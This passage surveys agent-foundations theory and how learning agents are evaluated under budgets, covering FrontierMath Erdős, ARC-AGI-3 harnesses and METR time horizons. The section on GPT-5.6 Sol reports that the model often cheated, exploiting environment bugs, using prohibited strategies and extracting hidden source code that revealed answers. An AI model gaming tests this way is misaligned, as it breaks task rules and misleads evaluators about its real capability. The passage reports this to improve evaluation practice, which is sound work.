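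The dispute continued in 2025. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) describes the search for a mathematical theory of agents as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, and struggles to see how experiments would help the current work. An anonymous reader objected that most elegant mathematics never has a practical use, and that researchers need observations to find the parts that do. Even a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time may be useless if its constants are too large. Another reader pointed out that Turing machines and information theory came from this kind of abstract thinking, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. Alex_Altair wants the theory to make testable predictions about current systems, but had no theory ready to test after more than three years of work.

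Older idealised criteria have led to some predictions. In the same discussion, Cole Wyeth says he predicted that language models could approximate Solomonoff induction from the examples in their prompts, without further training, and that an experiment found they could. He calls the connection to theory very loose.

Ngo also wrote in that discussion, in about autumn 2025, that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He does not explain what changed his mind, so his comment does little to settle the question.

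### When the approximation replaces the ideal

Telling an agent to approximate an ideal is of limited use, because the agent cannot measure how far it is from behaviour it cannot calculate, and partial imitation can do harm. A perfect chess player might give up its queen to force a win 15 moves later. A program that copies the sacrifice but cannot find the remaining moves loses its queen without securing the win. Demski therefore wants a theory of approximation that identifies which changes help an agent that will never reach the ideal.

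He points out that a good theory of this kind can replace the ideal it started from. Demski had earlier designed a set of ideal probabilities for logical sentences, similar to Solomonoff's for sequences. Two colleagues modified it and found that the method for approximating their version had a desirable property of its own. Researchers then studied such properties directly, which eventually led to logical induction. A logical inductor's prices still converge to coherent probabilities, but the theory is useful mostly for what it shows about the prices before they converge.

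Game theory offers another example, the correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through signals and none can gain by ignoring its own signal. Two drivers who obey a traffic light are in such an equilibrium. The definition does not specify how players reach one. Foster and Vohra showed that repeated play approaches correlated equilibria if every player makes calibrated forecasts of the others' moves and chooses its best response. A programmer can use this learning rule to decide what an agent should do before it reaches equilibrium.

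Maximising expected utility is one ideal that remains useful. Some theorems show that an agent that accepts every change that improves some outcomes and worsens none will end up acting as if it had probabilities and maximised expected utility. Demski seems to think that agents still need probabilities and can't simply look for such changes, because most real choices make some outcomes better and others worse, and the agent has to weigh them.

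### Judging agents by the criteria they satisfy

Demski and Kosoy approach criteria for agents differently. Kosoy prefers to judge an agent by what it achieves, because researchers can only speculate about how intelligent agents work inside. Her usual criterion is a bound on regret, which refers only to reward. Predictions still matter, because the algorithms she uses to prove such bounds maintain and test hypotheses about the environment. She sees no similar reason to build formal logic into an agent, since nobody has shown that it helps the agent earn more reward.

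Demski is less certain which kind of regret to bound. He wants criteria that explain abilities people clearly have, such as judging how likely an unproved conjecture is. Logical induction requires too much computation to be how people do this, but he thinks it clarified what it means to do it well. He also argues that once an agent knows the rules of chess, thinking time should limit its progress more than the number of games it has played.

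Kosoy suggests that an agent could learn by thinking if it could run programs of its choice on a computer. She calls this idea Turing reinforcement learning and described it as half-baked. Suppose a 100-bit program predicts the environment correctly but takes a minute per prediction, and the agent must act within a second. A 10,000-bit program makes the same predictions almost instantly. By the earlier formula for a finite class, 1,479 real examples are enough to find a 100-bit program with at most 5% error, with 99% confidence. Finding a 10,000-bit program directly would take about 139,000.

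If the agent has found the right short program, it can run that program on 139,000 invented cases while idle and use the results to choose a fast program. This takes about 96 days of computing but requires no more real examples, provided the invented cases resemble real ones. The estimate excludes the time needed to search for both programs, which could be far longer. Even so, it shows how computation can replace experience in a theory that evaluates agents only by reward.

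Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to put AI safety on this kind of foundation, using regret bounds that feasible algorithms can meet. A designer could not use a bound that only AIXI can meet to work out what a real machine can achieve. A proof that a polynomial-time algorithm meets a bound gives the designer an algorithm to start from and a limit on how much it loses while learning. If no feasible algorithm can meet a bound, researchers must weaken the bound or assume more about the environment. The agenda also includes delegation to an advisor, which is meant to deal with traps.

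By 2026, the agenda had produced feasible algorithms for some simple decisions, such as Kosoy and Pathak's learner for robust bandits. Its √T regret bound, ignoring other factors, works out to an average of 0.001 per round after a million rounds. But the learner covers only decisions that do not affect later ones, and Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results suggest that extending it will require further assumptions. Kosoy's 2019 work on delegation covers long-term consequences and traps, but its bounds are very loose. Neither result gives a useful guarantee for an agent that must plan ahead in a complex and dangerous environment.

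### What logical induction does not bound

The 2020 ARCHES report criticises logical induction for giving no upper bounds on a reasoner's capabilities and no estimates of how much computation they require. The criticism is notable because Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the report, also helped to develop logical induction.

The definition of a logical inductor sets no upper bound on how well a system can reason. It requires only that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the system, so a system that also resists exponential-time traders meets it. Knowing that a system is a logical inductor therefore does not help an overseer who wants to be sure that it cannot work out a secret key, because a system can meet the criterion whether it works out the key immediately or takes a billion years.

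Even if the overseer knows the system's computing budget, say 10²⁵ operations, they cannot use the theory to predict which facts the system will have learned by the time it has used that budget. A developer therefore cannot use the theory to work out how much computation would make a system dangerous or useful.

Cryptography can supply some upper bounds, such as the limit on predicting a secure generator's output. But these bounds apply only to precisely defined tasks and depend on unproved assumptions. They do little to limit how well an agent might perform at a task such as persuading an overseer to switch off a safeguard.

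### Which properties survive approximation?

A designer who wants to borrow from an idealised criterion can test each of its guarantees separately by replacing "all programs" with a list the machine can run, replacing "eventually" with a deadline, allowing for small calculation errors, and checking whether the proof still holds.

Solomonoff induction's limit on mistakes passes this test. Suppose a predictor uses 1,000 fast programs with equal weights and always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. If one program is always right, the predictor makes at most nine mistakes, by the earlier halving argument. If rounding cuts some of the starting weights by up to half, the maximum rises to ten. The guarantee holds from the first prediction, on any machine that can run 1,000 programs per bit.

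The approximation loses generality because the list may not contain a correct program. In that case, the designer can use the exponential weighting method from the regret game, which keeps the total loss over 1,000 rounds within about 59 of that of the best program on the list.

A logical inductor's prices become coherent probabilities only in the limit. No program, however long it runs, can produce fully coherent prices for all the sentences of arithmetic on any single day. Coherent prices would be 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. If a program could produce them, we could write another program, q, that uses it to calculate today's price for the sentence "q outputs 1". If the price is 1, q outputs 0, so arithmetic refutes a sentence priced at 1. At any other price, q outputs 1, so arithmetic proves a sentence priced below 1.

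More computation per day cannot fix this, because q can run the improved reasoner too. A designer who needs consistent probabilities by a certain date has to accept a weaker guarantee, such as consistency among 20 chosen sentences, given only the logical relations already proved. Those sentences have at most about a million combinations of truth values, so a computer can check all of them.

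## How should learning agents be tested when computation is limited?

Once a guarantee specifies a deadline and a limit on computation, people can test whether a real agent meets it. The test also has a budget, and changing that budget can change which of two agents scores higher.

### Curves that cross

Suppose that after training on n examples, agent A has an error of 0.5n^(−0.1) and agent B has an error of min(1, 50n^(−0.5)).

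| Examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 100 million | 0.08 | 0.005 |

The curves meet where n^0.4 = 100, so n = 100^2.5, or 100,000. B has the better rate and is the better choice in the limit, but with 10,000 examples it makes about two and a half times as many errors as A.

Setting a target error instead of a budget doesn't avoid the problem, because whether A or B needs fewer examples depends on the target. To reach an error of 20%, A needs about 9,500 examples and B needs 62,500. To reach 1%, A needs about 10¹⁷ and B needs 25 million.

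The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in examples or computation. If B takes 100 times as much computation per example, the curves cross at about 32 million units of computation, when A has trained on 32 million examples and B on only 316,000. With 10 million units, A still performs better, although B would perform much better than A if both had 10 million examples.

Evaluators should report performance as a curve over budget, and name the budget and its unit whenever they compare agents. This shows how soon an agent learns and how much computation it needs, which any claim of learnability must include. A ranking can omit the budget only if one agent's curve stays below the other's at every budget. Since training can replace thinking time, the report should give both the training budget and the budget for each task, where the developer discloses them.

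### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a benchmark with an explicit budget. It consists of 68 conjectures from the problem lists of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

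The published costs let us plot Astra's score against spending as a short curve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom measured Astra's spending at an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's. The actual prices were about twice as high, so the attempts that reached the spending limit had cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but they did not count that disproof.

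| Budget per conjecture | Conjectures settled |
|---|---|
| Under $218 | 0 |
| $218 to $246 | 1 |
| $247 to $404 | 2 |
| $405 to $545 | 3 |

Every row comes from one run of one model. The curve is approximate because Astra could check how much money it had left and paced its work accordingly. When it had spent $300, the tool showed only about $160. With a true limit of $200, it might have worked differently and settled something.

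The wrong prices also affect the reported cost of the run. Adamczewski and Bloom put it at roughly $20,000, the cost of 68 attempts at $300 each, but their own figures for each attempt give a total of about $37,000.

Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra settled 5 of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000. It settled two of the five in only one of three attempts each, and another in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, and none of these 172 attempts succeeded.

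Both 2 and 5 are correct, but only the 2 can be compared with the other models' zeros, because those models got no extra attempts. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem per attempt, three attempts raise that chance to about 70%. In an earlier example from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

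The average cost of a solution also depends on the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom use the benchmark score to estimate it at roughly $10,000. All the attempts together cost about $44,000 per settled conjecture.

The $300 also has to pay for both finding a proof and writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the Lean library lacked. A model could therefore find a proof and run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

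Astra's 3% score was also a poor guide to how many conjectures would still be open two months later. By October 29, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Evaluators will have to leave out the solved conjectures when testing models that may have trained on the solutions.

### One model, two harnesses

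A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can retain between steps. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

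| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter score | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |

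In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the harness is part of the machine. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

Comparisons between models are unfair when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same unfair comparison. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations greatly improved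 Sol's score.

The effort setting is also a poor measure of budget. Under both harnesses, Astra cost more with no reasoning effort than with the maximum, probably because a model that hasn't worked out the rules of a game keeps making moves. Under the Standard harness, it also scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort. Plotting these scores against cost would suggest that spending more makes the model worse. To produce a useful budget curve, evaluators need to set limits in advance, because a run's cost depends partly on how well it goes.

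ARC Prize also counts the actions a model takes. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. The number of actions measures how much experience an agent needs, while the cost in dollars is closer to a measure of computation, and an agent can use little of one and a lot of the other.

### What a time horizon measures

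The evaluation nonprofit METR fixes a success rate and asks how difficult a task an agent can do at that rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Their average time on successful attempts becomes the length of the task.
2. The AI agent makes six independent attempts at each task, with limits on tokens and time.
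3. A logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. The measure assumes a finite budget because each attempt stops at a limit. METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since a tight limit could shorten the measured horizon of an agent that was still making progress.

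The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the gap depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose agent C has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are even at 4 hours, 2 to 1 at 2 hours and 4 to 1 at 1 hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 1 hour. Agent D has a 50% horizon of 3 hours, but its odds fall by a factor of four with each doubling, so its 80% horizon is 1.5 hours. D therefore ranks above C at 80%, even though it ranks below C at 50%.

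The success rate that matters depends on the work. If a project needs ten independent tasks to succeed in a row, an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks finishes about one project in 1,000, and one that succeeds on 80% finishes about one in nine. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to the 50% ones but are much shorter. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which for agent C would be about two and a half minutes. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

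A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI systems by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time for the length of tasks AI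 systems can complete can hide this difference.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon and got three very different values. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
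|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in two, cheating in five and failing in three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which suits a user who wants work done within the rules. But it may underestimate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all of Sol's data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

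METR considered none of the three values robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far more capable than other leading models.

Part of the problem was that the test had too few difficult tasks. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Sol. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that an evaluator can find the upper end of a model's range only if the model fails some tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the 12-hour estimate for it had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

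Longer tasks are expensive to add to a test because people have to do them first, so the evaluator's budget limits what anyone can learn about the agent. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models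 scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Outside the tested range

A score applies only to the kind of task that produced it, since a model that fails at designing evaluations may still do very well at coding. Rankings can change even between related fields. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave Astra a record 170 on its index of mathematical ability, but on software engineering Astra scored 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that recent gains in programming and mathematics may not carry over to tasks whose answers are harder to check, partly because easily checked tasks are natural targets for training.

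Critics disagree with METR's defenders about how much this matters. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI systems handle much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than METR's chart implies. He adds that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's systems can complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart predict. METR cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Both sets of measurements can be right because they cover different tasks, but it is a mistake to use one to forecast the other without checking how they are related.

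Extrapolating to a larger budget is risky for a similar reason. In the opening example, agent B's error stays at 1 until it has 2,500 examples, so someone who tested it only on smaller samples could not tell it apart from an agent that never learns.

No test can confirm or refute a guarantee in the limit. An agent could learn as some agent B does for its first billion examples and then guess at random forever. It would pass every test B passes that uses fewer than a billion examples. Another agent could guess at random for the first billion examples and then learn as B does. It would fail those tests but still meet every guarantee in the limit that B meets.

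### What proofs and tests add to each other

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. The schedule of runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds needs a machine at most four times as fast for every possible deadline, which no finite list of trials could establish. Tests can show how much the schedule loses in practice, whether a proof's assumptions hold on a real machine, and how large its constants are.

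Theory and testing can be combined to draw a learning curve. Suppose A's error has been proved to fall like n^(−0.1) and B's like n^(−0.5), but the constants are unknown. If one test of each at 10,000 examples gives errors of 0.20 and 0.50, those results are enough to work out both constants and predict that the curves will cross at 100,000 examples. A test at 1,000 examples would wrongly predict a crossing at about 32,000, because B's error is not yet falling at its proved rate. Testing at two or three sizes would reveal the problem.

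Evaluators can also use proofs to work out how much a test can establish. If they draw tasks independently from the same source that the agent will face in use, 68 tasks are enough to estimate its success rate to within 16 percentage points with 95% confidence, by a standard bound on sampling error. Getting within 1 point takes about 18,400 tasks. The bound cannot be used to generalize from the 68 Erdős conjectures to mathematics as a whole, because Bloom picked them by hand for their interest and difficulty.

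Testing for rare disasters takes even more trials. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one episode in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent episodes without one. If the disaster is a trap, the evaluator has to run the trials in an environment that can be reset, such as a simulator, and then argue that the real environment works the same way, which more simulator trials cannot show.

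### What an evaluation report should state

- **Scores at several budgets.** A test at 10,000 examples alone would hide the fact that B overtakes A at 100,000.
- **The limits on each attempt, their units and the prices used.** Metering Astra at the wrong prices nearly doubled its real budget and almost added a third conjecture to its score. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another benchmark that allows a million output tokens per attempt, which readers cannot compare with $300 without knowing the price per token.
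- **The number of attempts and how they combine.** Astra settled 2 conjectures in one attempt each and 5 across all attempts.
- **The harness, including what the agent can remember.** Leaving it out made 99.9% and 7.8% look like results from the same test.
- **The success rate and the uncertainty.** Agents C and D change places between 50% and 80%, and an estimate of 12 hours can come with an interval of 5 to 66.
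- **The rule for cheating, and the results under other rules.** Sol's horizon was 11 hours or over 270, depending on the rule.
- **How the evaluator chose the tasks, and when their solutions became public.** Astra leads in mathematics but not in software engineering, and 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions within about two months.
- **The range in which the test can tell agents apart.** Above 16 hours, METR's earlier set had too few tasks that the best models failed.
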